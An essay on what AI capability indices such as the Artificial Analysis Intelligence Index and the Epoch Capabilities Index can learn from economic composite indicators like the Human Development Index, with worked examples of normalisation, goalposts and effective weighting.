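# What AI capability indices can learn from composite indicators in economics and statistics

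## What is a composite indicator, and are AI capability indices composite indicators?

A composite indicator is a single number computed from several measurements by a stated rule. The best-known example is probably the Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, schooling and income into one score for each country. Economists and statisticians have built composite indicators for decades, mostly to compare countries or track prices, and have published many manuals, audits and arguments about how to build them.

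People who test AI models now do something similar. They run a model on several benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks, and combine the scores into a capability index, a single figure for how capable the model is. "Index" is the usual short word for a composite indicator, and the measurements that go into one are its components. How much of the experience from economics and statistics applies to capability indices depends on what kind of index they are.

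### The handbook's definition and its ten steps

The standard manual is the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008). The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies that publishes comparative statistics, wrote it with the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. The *Handbook* defines a composite indicator as a set of individual indicators compiled into a single index "on the basis of an underlying model". Ideally, the index measures something with several dimensions that no single indicator can capture, such as competitiveness or sustainability.

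The word "model" suggests more scientific rigour than building a composite involves. The OECD concedes that the work depends more on the modeller's craftsmanship than on accepted scientific rules, and that a composite is justified by its fitness for purpose and acceptance by peers. Composite indicators are common nonetheless. The OECD cites a 2006 count of more than 160, and Mazziotta and Pareto (2022), two statisticians at Italy's national statistical institute, cite a later review that covers over 400.

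The handbook sets out ten steps:

1. Theoretical framework: define what the index should measure and divide it into parts.
2. Data selection: choose components for relevance, soundness and coverage.
3. Missing data: estimate the gaps, and record how reliable the estimates are.
4. Multivariate analysis: check how the components move together and whether that fits the framework.
5. Normalisation: put components with different units on a common scale.
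6. Weighting and aggregation: decide how much each component counts, and whether a high value on one may make up for a low value on another.
7. Uncertainty and sensitivity analysis: recompute the index under other defensible choices.
8. Back to the data: take the result apart again to see what drives it.
9. Links to other indicators: compare the index with outside measures.
10. Visualisation: present the result clearly and accurately.

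Mazziotta (2024) still taught these ten steps, in this order, in a webinar sixteen years later. The first step matters most here. The OECD wants builders to decide what they would like to measure before they look at what data exist. Its example is an innovation index that adds research spending to the number of new products. Spending is an input and new products are an output, so spending does not belong in an index meant to measure innovation performance.

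### Three familiar examples

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has published the Human Development Index (HDI) since 1990. According to the UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025), the HDI measures health by life expectancy at birth, knowledge by expected and mean years of schooling, and standard of living by national income per head, adjusted for price differences between countries. The UNDP scales each of these three dimensions and then takes their geometric mean, which is the cube root of their product.

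A consumer price index compares periods instead of countries. A statistical office collects the prices of a basket of goods and services that households buy and averages the price changes, weighting each by the item's share of household spending. If the index rises from 100 one year to 103 the next, the basket costs 3% more.

World rankings are a looser group of composite indicators, which includes university league tables and the World Bank's former Ease of Doing Business Index. In 2011, that index was the simple average of a country's ranks on ten lists, such as getting credit and paying taxes. *Newsweek*'s 2010 ranking of the "World's Best Countries", which put Finland first, had many components, and several were themselves composite indices, including Doing Business.

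### Who chooses the components and the weights

These examples differ in how much freedom their makers had. *Mashup Indices of Development* (Ravallion, 2011) divides composite indices on this basis. Martin Ravallion was then an economist at the World Bank, which produced several of the indices he criticised.

He put gross domestic product (GDP) on one side. It adds up the goods and services that an economy produces, using prices as weights. If a haircut costs ten times as much as a loaf of bread, one haircut counts for ten loaves, and no official picked that ratio. Economic theory helps show when the weights are wrong. Market prices are defensible if markets are complete, competitive and undistorted. Where markets don't meet those conditions, for instance because of rationing, economists have to replace market prices with estimates of what prices ought to be. Using national income as a measure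 of welfare also requires a deduction for inequality. People argue about all of this, but within a theory. Consumer price indices arguably belong on the same side, since their weights come from what households spend.

Ravallion put "mashup" indices on the other side, borrowing web developers' word for a page that mixes data from different sources. The maker of a mashup index chooses both the components and the weights, limited only by what data are available. The World Bank, for example, computed two indices from the same sixteen components of its assessments of borrowers' policies. One gave equal weight to each of four groups of components. The other, which the Bank used to allocate cheap loans, put a weight of 0.68 on the governance group, 0.24 on the average of the other three groups, and 0.08 on the performance of the country's existing projects.

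Ravallion also counted the HDI as a mashup. This is the contestable part of his scheme, because the HDI's creators do claim a theoretical basis in the work of the economist Amartya Sen, who argued for judging well-being by what people are able to do and be. Ravallion replied that Sen's writings do not lead to this particular index. Sen questioned income as a measure of welfare and remarked that a long life reflects the quantity of life more than its quality. Above all, a formula that rewards both income and life expectancy implies that a year of life is worth some amount of income, and Ravallion found nothing in Sen from which to derive that amount. His objection seems right about the weights. Sen's ideas may explain why the index includes health and schooling, but not how much each should count.

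Ravallion granted that a "mashup" index could in principle tell us more than any of its components, though the name sounds like an insult. Whether such an index is better than publishing the components side by side is a separate dispute.

### Components as definition, components as symptoms

A different distinction comes from psychometrics, the theory of psychological and educational testing. It concerns how the components relate to what is being measured.

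Bollen and Bauldry, in *Three Cs in Measurement Models*, trace one tradition back to the psychologist Charles Spearman, who in 1904 treated people's results on a group of tests as products of their intelligence. In its simplest form the model is

score on test *i* = *λᵢ* × hidden quantity + error*ᵢ*

where *λᵢ* is the strength with which the hidden quantity shows up in test *i*. The scores are symptoms. A person's intelligence raises the scores, and raising one score by coaching does not raise the intelligence.

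In the other case, the components define what the index measures. The index is an exact weighted sum of them (or, as with the HDI, a weighted product), and it has no error term because there is no separate underlying quantity to estimate. When life expectancy rises, the HDI rises because life expectancy is part of it. Hardly anyone would say that a hidden level of human development rose first and made people live longer.

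In an intermediate case, the indicators cause a real condition that is distinct from them, as divorce, a new job and moving house may all cause stress. A defender of the HDI could similarly say that health, schooling and income produce human development without being identical to it. Rhemtulla, van Bork and Borsboom (2015) give a reason to doubt this defence. They argue that causes alone do not determine which hidden quantity they are causes of. Identifying that quantity also requires some of its effects, and the HDI contains no separate set of effects.

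The difference matters in practice when someone drops a component. If ten tests measure the same hidden quantity equally well, with independent errors of the same size, the error of their average is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tests. Dropping one test makes that error about 5% larger, but the average still measures the same quantity. Dropping schooling from the HDI changes what the index measures. Countries with long lives, high incomes and little schooling move up, and better data would not reconcile the old and new rankings. *Proportional structural effects of formative indicators* (Franke, Preacher and Rigdon, 2008) quotes the rule for this case from an earlier paper by Bollen and Lennox: "omitting an indicator is omitting a part of the construct".

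So the lessons of the HDI and the world rankings apply most directly to capability indices whose components define their subject. For these indices, choosing or weighting the benchmarks differently changes what the number means. If the benchmarks are instead symptoms of a hidden quantity, the builder has to ask, as a test designer would, whether that one quantity really accounts for the scores and how precisely the benchmarks measure it. Only if it does account for them can the builder drop or swap benchmarks without changing what the index measures. If the scores depend on several separate abilities, removing the tests of one ability changes what the index measures.

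Kruasom (2026), in *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research*, warns against settling the matter by checking whether the components correlate. Components can correlate because they share a method or an environment, and researchers who infer a common cause from the correlations have the reasoning backwards. The handbook offers little help on this point, since the OECD listed the relation between "effect and cause indicators" among the subjects for future editions.

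### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, publishes an Intelligence Index whose set of evaluations has changed across versions. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the latest version, 5.0.1, as a weighted average of nine evaluations in four categories that each count for 25%.

| Category | Evaluation | What the model has to do | Weight |
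|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase v1.1 | Tasks from multi-week business projects with thousands of source files | 15% |
| | AutomationBench-AA | Workflows across simulated business apps | 5% |
| | GDP.pdf | Questions about long professional documents | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to open-source software | 15% |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Tasks on a computer's command line | 10% |
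| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Command-line tasks from five domains | 15% |
| | CritPt v2 (hard subset) | 40 problems with numbers, formulas or code as answers | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 3,000 open questions; accuracy counts 10%, not making up answers 5% | 15% |
| | HLE-Diamond | 1,000 questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge | 10% |

A model that gains ten percentage points on FrontierCode gains 1.5 points on the index, while the same gain on GDP.pdf adds 0.5 points. AA-Briefcase is the only component not already scored as a share between 0 and 1. It produces an Elo rating, which is based on wins and losses, as in chess. To convert this rating, Artificial Analysis subtracts 500, divides by 2,000 and limits the result to between 0 and 1.

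This index is a composite indicator as the handbook defines it. It is also what Ravallion calls a mashup, because no theory of intelligence implies that the four main headings should have equal weight, or that a business project should count three times as much as a set of long documents. The HDI also weights its main headings equally.

Its place in the other classification is a little less clear, because the company's description and its formula suggest different answers. Artificial Analysis calls the index a "synthesis of overall language model intelligence", which could mean a hidden quantity. The formula, however, is an exact weighted sum. It does not estimate a hidden quantity, and the choice of components determines what the index covers. For example, the company tests multilingual ability separately, so writing poor Swahili does not lower a model's score. It seems best to treat the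 nine evaluations as a definition, which means that replacing two of them would change what the index measures, even if the name stayed the same.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI builds its index in another way. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) borrows from item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the central formula:

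expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* is the benchmark's slope. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. The slope measures how sharply scores rise around that point. WeirdML and ARC-AGI, two benchmarks in the ECI, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI. A model with an ECI of 150 should score 59% and 72%.

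Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from a table of scores, which covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. Many scores are missing from such a table. The paper behind the index, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), used 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. The fit works because enough models have been tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks. Epoch now includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 0.1 and 0.9, since a score near either end gives little information about how capable the model is. The method is Bayesian, so it produces a range of plausible values for each model. Epoch publishes the mean and a 90% interval.

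The scores alone don't determine the scale's zero point or the size of its unit. Adding 10 to every *C* and every *D* leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling every *C* and *D* while halving every *a*. Epoch fixes the zero point and the unit by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one ECI point is a twentieth of the distance between those two models. Neither of them has an interval of its own, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them.

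Epoch AI's *Overview* calls the ECI a "composite metric", and it easily meets the handbook's definition. The ECI has an underlying model in a much stricter sense than the OECD required. Unusually for a composite indicator, an AI model's value can change when other models' results are added, even if nobody has tested that model again, because Epoch fits everything jointly.

By Ravallion's division, the ECI is a mashup in its choice of benchmarks but not in how it combines their scores. The rule for combining scores comes from item response theory, an established theory of tests, and the data determine how much each benchmark influences the result. But item response theory doesn't specify which abilities make up AI capability, and capability indices have no equivalent of the principle national accountants use to decide what belongs in GDP. The list of benchmarks is therefore Epoch AI's choice.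 It looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and not yet too easy, and leaves out those that report Elo ratings because the formula needs scores between 0 and 1.

In the other classification, the ECI is designed as a symptom index. Epoch AI compares it to an IQ test that captures "a broad, underlying capability". If that comparison is right, Epoch can retire old benchmarks and add new ones without changing what the index measures, which would be a large advantage over the Artificial Analysis index.

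The evidence that a single number can capture capability is mixed. Ho and colleagues write that capability "of course" does not reduce cleanly to one number, and that they assumed it did for simplicity. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the fitted formula still explains 81% of the variation on average. But the errors follow a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which tests work with images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse than predicted on coding. Dropping the coding benchmarks would therefore probably lower Claude models' scores relative to Gemini's, which would change what the index measures, if only slightly.

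Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) offers two explanations for why benchmark scores rise together and leaves open which is right. There may be a general factor, like IQ. Or AI companies may work on every domain before each release, buying training data for each one separately, in which case the scores have no common cause inside the model. If the second explanation is right, the ECI is closer to the HDI than its formula suggests. Health, schooling and income also tend to rise together across countries, but people don't generally take that as proof that a hidden quantity causes all three.

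Epoch's separate ECIs for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity can be used to partly test whether the benchmarks all reflect a single underlying capability. They share the scale of the general index, so a model with 160 in mathematics and 155 overall is better at mathematics than its general capability would predict. If such gaps are often larger than the uncertainty in the estimates, the benchmarks reflect more than one capability.

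## How are unlike measurements put on one scale?

India's life expectancy is 72.5 years and its national income per head is $10,332. Adding the two gives 10,404.5, which is almost all income and would change if income were measured in rupees. Before averaging such components, an index's builder has to normalise them, or put them on a common scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index does this inside its statistical model, while most composite indicators use simpler formulas.

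### Four formulas

Suppose a unit, such as a country or an AI model, has the value *x* on some component. The common formulas are:

- Min-max scaling: (*x* − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)
- Standardisation, which produces a z-score: (*x* − mean) / standard deviation
- Distance to the leader: *x* / leader's value
- Rank: 1 + the number of units with a better value

Min-max scaling and standardisation both subtract one constant and divide by another, so they preserve the order of the units and the relative size of the gaps between them. If A leads B by twice as many years as B leads C, A's lead over B is still twice B's lead over C after scaling. Both methods discard the original unit of measurement and zero point. Min-max scaling depends only on the lowest and highest values. Standardisation, which produces z-scores, uses every unit's value and gives all components the same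 standard deviation, which affects how much each one counts in the index.

Distance to the leader preserves ratios, so it only makes sense if zero means "none". This works for income but not for Elo ratings, where only the differences matter. If two models have ratings of 1,000 and 1,500, the weaker has 67% of the leader's rating. Adding 1,000 to both changes no prediction about which model will win, but the weaker model then has 80% of the leader's rating.

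Ranks preserve only the order of the values. In UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025* (2025), Türkiye is one place below Oman and one place above Kuwait. It trails Oman by 0.005 on the Human Development Index and leads Kuwait by 0.001, but the ranks don't show that the first gap is larger. Ranking does prevent one extremely high value from distorting the rest of the scale, which helps when the data are poor.

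### Fixed goalposts in the HDI

The HDI uses min-max scaling, but UNDP sets the lowest and highest values, called goalposts, in advance instead of taking them from the latest data. UNDP describes the lower goalposts as "natural zeros" and the upper ones as "aspirational targets".

The newest HDI values, for 2025, come from UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026* (2026). India's components appear in IANS's *India's entry into high human development category follows 35 years of steady gains* (2026), a news agency's summary of a government factsheet. With the goalposts from the 2025 technical notes, they scale as follows:

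| Component | India, 2025 | Lower goalpost | Upper goalpost | Scaled value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy at birth | 72.5 years | 20 | 85 | 0.808 |
| Expected years of schooling | 13 | 0 | 18 | 0.722 |
| Mean years of schooling | 7.3 | 0 | 15 | 0.487 |
| National income per head (2021 dollars, adjusted for price differences) | $10,332 | $100 | $75,000 | 0.701 |

The health index is (72.5 − 20) / (85 − 20) = 0.808. The education index is the average of the two scaled schooling values, 0.604. For income, UNDP takes natural logarithms first:

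(ln 10,332 − ln 100) / (ln 75,000 − ln 100) = 0.701

Together, the three indices give an HDI of 0.699. The published value is 0.700. Rounding in the inputs can explain the difference, so UNDP probably used the same goalposts in 2026.

UNDP takes the logarithm of income because it uses income as a stand-in for what people are able to do, and an extra dollar adds less to that when people are richer. On a logarithmic scale, equal percentage increases count equally. Doubling income from $1,000 to $2,000 adds 0.105 to the income index, and so does doubling it from $30,000 to $60,000. An extra $1,000 per head would add 0.014 to India's income index, but only 0.003 to that of a country with $50,000 per head. Without the logarithm, India's income index would be much lower, at 0.137.

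It also makes the index sensitive to small dollar changes in the lower goalpost. If UNDP raised it from $100 to $200, India's income index would fall from 0.701 to 0.666. Raising the upper goalpost by $1,000 would lower the index by less than 0.002. UNDP justifies the low minimum by pointing out that official data miss much of what people in the poorest economies produce for themselves or outside markets. This supports a low minimum but doesn't explain why UNDP chose $100.

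The other goalposts are better justified. The minimum for life expectancy is 20 years because no country fell below that in the twentieth century, and the maximum is 85 because UNDP considers it a realistic target for many countries. The minimum for schooling is zero because societies can exist without formal education. The maximum for children is 18 years, which corresponds to a master's degree in most countries. The maximum for adults is 15 years, the highest national average that UNDP expected for 2025. The newest data now reach that year.

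Nine countries, including Norway, Qatar and Singapore, had incomes above the goalpost of $75,000 per head in 2023, and UNDP gives them no credit for the excess. It evidently caps expected schooling in the same way, at 18 years. In the 2025 report, a child in Argentina could expect 18.8 years of schooling, but Argentina's published HDI of 0.865 can be reproduced only by counting those years as 18. Counting all 18.8 would give 0.872. Expected schooling in Türkiye, at 19.8 years, could therefore fall by more than a year and a half without changing the country's HDI.

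For income, the cut-off reflects a judgement that more money beyond some point doesn't make a country more developed. A cut-off for life expectancy is harder to defend, since an 86th year of life is presumably worth about as much as an 85th. So far the life expectancy cut-off has affected few places. Monaco was above 85 throughout 2011–2023, and Hong Kong was above it in 2019, 2021 and 2023.

Goalposts can also define what counts as equal achievement. For its Gender Development Index, UNDP scales women's life expectancy between 22.5 and 87.5 years and men's between 17.5 and 82.5, because it assumes women have a five-year biological advantage. In Ecuador, women live 80.1 years on average and men 74.7, and their health indices are nearly equal, at 0.887 and 0.879. With the HDI's ordinary goalposts, the indices would be 0.925 and 0.842.

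### Bounds taken from the current data

An index builder can avoid arguments about targets by using the lowest and highest values in the current data as the ends of the scale. But each unit's score then depends on which other units are in the data.

An invented index averages life expectancy and income, without taking logarithms. Country A has a life expectancy of 80 years and an income of $20,000 per head. Country B has 70 years and $40,000, and country C has 60 years and $10,000. A scores 1 on life expectancy and 0.33 on income, for an average of 0.67. B scores 0.5 and 1, for an average of 0.75, so B is ahead.

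Adding country D, a small oil state with a life expectancy of 75 years and an income of $110,000, moves the top of the income range from $40,000 to $110,000. A's income score falls from 0.33 to 0.10, and B's from 1 to 0.30. A now averages 0.55 and B 0.40, so A has overtaken B even though neither country's data changed. The wider range shrank the gap between their income scores, and A's longer life expectancy now outweighs it.

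The other formulas have related problems. This table shows the averages for A and B before and after D joins:

| Method | A before | B before | A after | B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max, bounds from current data | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Z-scores | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.27 | −0.15 |
| Distance to the leader | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Average rank (lower is better) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
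| Min-max, the HDI's fixed goalposts | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

Z-scores reverse the order too, because D's income increases the standard deviation. With distance to the leader, B stays ahead, but its lead almost disappears. Ranks turn a tie into a lead for A, because D comes between A and B on life expectancy.

Only the fixed goalposts give A and B the same scores with and without D. B's lead under them doesn't show that B is more developed, because A would lead by 0.86 to 0.84 if the index used the logarithm of income, as the HDI does. That lead would also be the same with or without D.

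### Progress common to all

Moving bounds also make it hard to see change over time. Suppose three countries have life expectancies of 60, 70 and 80 years, and ten years later each figure is five years higher. If a statistician standardises each year separately, the z-scores are −1.22, 0 and 1.22 both times, because the mean has risen by five years too. Ranks don't change either, nor do min-max scores whose bounds come from the current data. With the HDI's fixed goalposts, the values rise from 0.62, 0.77 and 0.92 to 0.69, 0.85 and 1.

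The main finding of UNDP's 2026 report is a slowdown. The global HDI rose by only 0.001 in 2025, compared with about 0.005 a year before 2020. Outside the pandemic years, this was the slowest progress since the index began. At the current pace, the world will reach very high human development, which starts at 0.800, around 2060 instead of around 2030. If UNDP standardised each year separately, the average country would score zero every year, and the index would not show this slowdown.

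India's result shows the same thing for ranks. Its HDI rose from 0.699 to 0.700, just enough to enter the "high human development" category for the first time, while its rank stayed at 127. As Makhana Mornings' *India’s Human Development Index hits 0.700, rank unchanged* (2026) points out, the category depends on a fixed score and the rank on how everyone else does. Cabo Verde, the country just above India, went from 0.700 to 0.703. Over a longer period the rank would be an even poorer guide to India's own progress, since its HDI was only 0.632 in 2015 according to IANS. (UNDP recalculates past values so that such comparisons are possible.)

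UNDP set the boundaries between these categories by taking the quartiles of each component over 2004–2013 and putting them into the HDI formula. It introduced the resulting cut-offs in 2014 and has kept them since, rather than recalculating them from newer data.

An index builder could do the same with z-scores by applying the mean and standard deviation of a base year to later years. The index would then show progress common to all. A z-score with fixed constants is min-max scaling with different goalposts, so the choice between the two formulas matters less than whether the constants change from year to year.

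Normalization constants that change with the set being scored would be a worse problem for capability indices than for country indices. UNDP ranks 193 countries, and the list hardly changes from year to year. New AI models appear constantly, and whoever runs the index decides which to include. Adding twenty small, weak models would lower the mean and raise the z-score of a typical strong model, even though that model hadn't improved.

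### Percentages and Elo ratings

Most benchmarks report the percentage of tasks a model solved. Averaging these percentages without rescaling them is also min-max scaling, with implicit goalposts of 0 and 100, which may be the wrong ones.

Random guessing scores about 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options and about 10% on one with ten. Artificial Analysis runs tests of both types, although neither is in its Intelligence Index. If 5% of a test's official answers are wrong, a model that gets everything right scores only about 95%. The useful range of a four-option test with that many errors is therefore about 25% to 95%. If that range is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, two models with raw scores of 60% and 90% get 0.50 and 0.93, so the gap between them is 0.43 instead of 0.30.

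The nine evaluations in the Intelligence Index mostly use open answers and practical tasks, where blind guessing earns little. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, appears to be the one exception, because a third of its weight goes to not making up answers. A model that declined every question would presumably make nothing up and receive the full 5 index points for this component. Zero on the component therefore doesn't correspond to having no ability. An index builder could fix this by setting the lower goalpost at the score of the best trivial strategy, such as guessing or always declining.

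Builders of capability indices also have to decide whether a percentage point should count the same everywhere on the scale, a question like the one about income and its logarithm. In a weighted average, it does. In Epoch AI's formula, capability depends on ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), where *p* is the expected score, so going from 98% to 99% takes about 18 times as much extra capability as going from 50% to 51%. That seems too much if the last few errors are due to faulty questions, but more reasonable if they are due to the hardest tasks. UNDP could appeal to a view about what income does for people, and a builder of a capability index needs a comparable view about what the last few percentage points represent.

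Artificial Analysis scores AA-Briefcase, the business-project benchmark in its Intelligence Index, with an Elo rating that combines the share of checks a model's work passes with the results of comparisons against other models' work. It converts the rating into a component using (Elo − 500) / 2,000, cut off at 0 and 1, which is min-max scaling with goalposts of 500 and 2,500. The company anchors the scale by giving GPT-5.5, at its medium reasoning setting, a rating of 1,000. That model's component value is therefore 0.25, which contributes 3.75 points to the index at the benchmark's 15% weight. Each additional 100 Elo points adds 0.75 index points until the rating reaches 2,500.

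These goalposts are harder to interpret than those for life expectancy. If the company uses the conventional Elo scale, a model rated 500 would win about 5% of comparisons with the anchor model, and a model rated 2,500 would lose about one in 5,600. Neither rating marks a meaningful threshold, since an Elo scale has no natural zero and no obvious target at the top.

Artificial Analysis avoids the problem that country D caused. It freezes a model's rating for the index when it adds the model, so models added later can't change the ratings the index uses for earlier ones. However, the index may then compare ratings that the company estimated on different dates and with different sets of competitors.

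The company also says it may update the two bounds as models improve, to keep "meaningful differentiation" between models. Doing so could bring back order reversal. Suppose model X has an Elo rating of 1,700 and gets 40 index points from the other components, while model Y has 1,300 and gets 42. With the current bounds, Elo adds 9 points for X and 6 for Y, so X leads 49 to 48. If the company raised the upper bound from 2,500 to 4,500, Elo would add only 4.5 and 3 points, and Y would lead 45 to 44.5. Both models would also appear to have got worse.

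The HDI's experience suggests giving a reason for each bound that doesn't depend on which units are in the data. AA-Briefcase, for example, could have human professionals do the same tasks and use their rating as a goalpost. A score of 1 would then refer to human performance instead of to the models being compared. It also makes sense to change bounds only in a new numbered version, and to publish every model's score under both the old and new bounds so readers can see how much of a change came from the models.

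The HDI is a poor guide to how long bounds will last, however. India's life expectancy rose by 3.2 years between 2015 and 2025, which is about 5% of the distance between the goalposts. At that rate UNDP can keep a goalpost for a long time, but AI models can move through much of a benchmark's range in a year or two. Artificial Analysis could reduce the need for changes by dropping the upper cut-off. UNDP has a reason to ignore income above $75,000, but better work on business projects doesn't stop being useful at an Elo rating of 2,500. Without the cut-off, a very strong model could get more than 15 points from this one component, though that may be a smaller problem than changing the bounds every year.

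## Do the weights give each component the importance they state?

Once the components are on a common scale, most index builders multiply each one by a stated weight, such as 20%, and add up the results. A component's influence on the ranking depends not only on its weight but also on how much its values vary and how closely they move with the other components. A component with a 20% weight is therefore usually not responsible for a fifth of the outcome, though readers naturally assume it is.

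### Where weights come from

Most composite indicators use equal weights, which are simple and protect the builder from accusations of favouring one component. The OECD points out that equal weights are still weights, and that they may hide the fact that the builder had no basis for choosing any. *Robust measurement of innovation performances in Europe* (Corrente, Garcia-Bernabeu and colleagues, 2019) lists them among the "objective" methods, which is too generous. The result also depends on what the builder makes equal. The HDI weights its three dimensions equally, so each of the two schooling components gets only a sixth of the weight. If all four components had equal weights, education would make up half of the index.

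Another option is to ask experts. In a budget allocation, each expert divides 100 points among the components, and the average allocations become the weights. This is quick and easy to explain, and the experts' involvement may make the index more acceptable. The OECD advises against using it for more than 10 to 12 components, because people then struggle to be consistent. The OECD also recommends experts on the whole subject, so a biodiversity index should not rely on ornithologists. Even good experts may give extra points to components that need urgent action but aren't more important.

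In a variant called the analytic hierarchy process, experts compare two components at a time, which lets the builder check whether their answers are consistent. The OECD tried both methods on the Technology Achievement Index, which ranks countries on eight components. Budget allocation gave the university component a weight of 18%, while paired comparisons gave it 25%. Such differences support the complaint in *Optimizing Data-driven Weights In Multidimensional Indexes* (2025) that weights based on opinions are particularly arbitrary.

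Principal component analysis takes the weights from the data instead of from expert judgement. It finds the weighted combination of components that varies most between units, which tends to give high weights to components that are strongly correlated with each other. *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing* (2026) objects that the method looks for variation rather than importance and can produce negative weights. The method also still requires judgement. When the OECD applied a related method, factor analysis, to the same technology index, the university component's weight was 16% with one standard way of extracting the factors and 2% with another.

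The "benefit of the doubt" method gives each unit, such as a country, the weights that favour it most. The builder divides a country's score by the highest score that any country would get with the same weights, and chooses the weights that maximise this ratio. Suppose country A scores 0.9 on health and 0.3 on education, B scores 0.5 and 0.8, and C scores 0.6 and 0.5. A can put all its weight on health, where it leads, and get a ratio of 1. B can do the same with education. C does best with 56% of the weight on health and 44% on education. With those weights, C scores 0.556 and A and B both score 0.633, so C's ratio is 0.88.

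With this method, no government can complain that other weights would have suited its country better, which helps when countries have different priorities. But the leading countries tie, and the index doesn't show their further progress. In the OECD's example, Finland, the United States and Sweden all scored 1. The method would be a poor choice for AI models, because without limits on the weights, a model that led on one benchmark and failed all the others would get the top score.

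The weights in a price index are shares of spending, which gives them a precise meaning that the 30 points an expert assigns to a component lack. If rent is 30% of household spending, a 10% rise in rent adds 3% to the cost of the basket. The main objection is that households that spend more have more influence on the weights, in proportion to their spending, so the index may poorly reflect the price increases that poorer households face.

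A capability index could similarly weight each kind of task by what customers pay AI companies for it. That would give almost no weight to work that models can't do yet, since hardly anyone pays AI companies for it. Weighting by the wages of people who do the work would avoid this problem, although wages also reflect how scarce a skill is.

### A dean with three criteria

Whatever their source, stated weights don't determine how much each component affects the differences between units. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, measure this effect with a ratio that the statistician Karl Pearson introduced in 1905:

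*S* = V(E(*y* | *x*)) / V(*y*)

Here *y* is the index and *x* is one component. E(*y* | *x*) is the average index value of units with a given value of *x*, and V is the variance. *S* is the component's effective importance. If *S* is 0.8, holding the component fixed would remove 80% of the variance of the index on average. If the average of *y* rises or falls in a straight line with *x*, *S* is the squared correlation between the two. For other cases, Paruolo and his colleagues fitted a smooth curve to the data.

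The paper's example is a university dean who rates staff on publications, teaching and administrative work, with a weight of one third each. If the three are first assumed to be uncorrelated, with a variance of 7 for publications and 1 for each of the others, the variance of the index is (7 + 1 + 1) / 9 = 1. Publications contribute 7/9 of this variance, so their effective importance is 0.78, while teaching and administrative work have 1/9 each. Publications are therefore seven times as important as teaching, despite the equal weights. The paper gives 1/63 instead of 1/9 for each of the other two, but this must be a slip, because its own formula gives 1/9 and the three values have to add up to 1 when the components are uncorrelated.

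The dean can fix this by standardising the three criteria, so that each has a variance of 1. Now suppose that teaching and administrative work have a correlation of 0.7, while publications remain uncorrelated with both. The effective importance of publications is

1 / (3 + 2 × 0.7) = 0.23

and that of each of the other two is

(1 + 0.7)² / (3 + 2 × 0.7) = 0.66

Someone who is good at teaching tends to be good at administration as well and gains on both counts, while a good researcher gains on only one. Teaching is now almost three times as important as publications. (The values add up to more than 1 because holding teaching fixed also removes much of the variation in administrative work.)

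Principal component analysis would make things worse for the researchers. The combination with the most variance is equal parts teaching and administrative work, so publications would get a weight of zero.

### What the published indices showed

Paruolo and colleagues calculated effective importance for six published indices. For the 2009 HDI, which still combined four components with a weighted average, they used the 142 countries with complete data.

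| Component of the 2009 HDI | Stated weight | Effective importance |
|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy | 33% | 0.80 |
| Adult literacy | 22% | 0.78 |
| Enrolment in education | 11% | 0.81 |
| GDP per head | 33% | 0.84 |

Enrolment was as important as life expectancy, although its weight was a third as large. The correlations between the components ranged from 0.70 to 0.81, so the countries ranked in roughly the same order on each. The paper calls the weights in such a case "little more than cosmetic".

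The 2010 edition gave its three dimensions equal weights, and their effective importance was also nearly equal, at 0.84 to 0.90. This is a good result for UNDP, but it was an easy test to pass, because the dimensions are so strongly correlated that quite different weights would also have produced nearly equal importance.

Correlations were much lower in the 2008 university ranking by the *Times Higher Education Supplement*, a British newspaper, averaging 0.24. The last column here rescales the importance values to add up to 100%, apart from rounding.

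| Component of the 2008 ranking | Stated weight | Effective importance | Share of total importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion of academics | 40% | 0.81 | 36% |
| Opinion of employers | 10% | 0.54 | 24% |
| Teacher/student ratio | 20% | 0.21 | 9% |
| Citations per faculty member | 20% | 0.38 | 17% |
| International staff | 5% | 0.12 | 5% |
| International students | 5% | 0.16 | 7% |

The teacher/student ratio, included to represent teaching, had less than half the importance its weight suggested. The two opinion surveys together had 50% of the weight but 61% of the importance. The employer survey accounts for all of the excess, presumably because employers admire many of the same universities as academics do.

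The largest gap between stated and effective importance was in the Sustainable Society Index. It gave "sustainable use of resources" and "sustainable world" a weight of two sevenths each, but their effective importance was 0.64 and 0.06. Some of the index's five parts were negatively correlated, so differences between countries partly cancelled out in the overall score.

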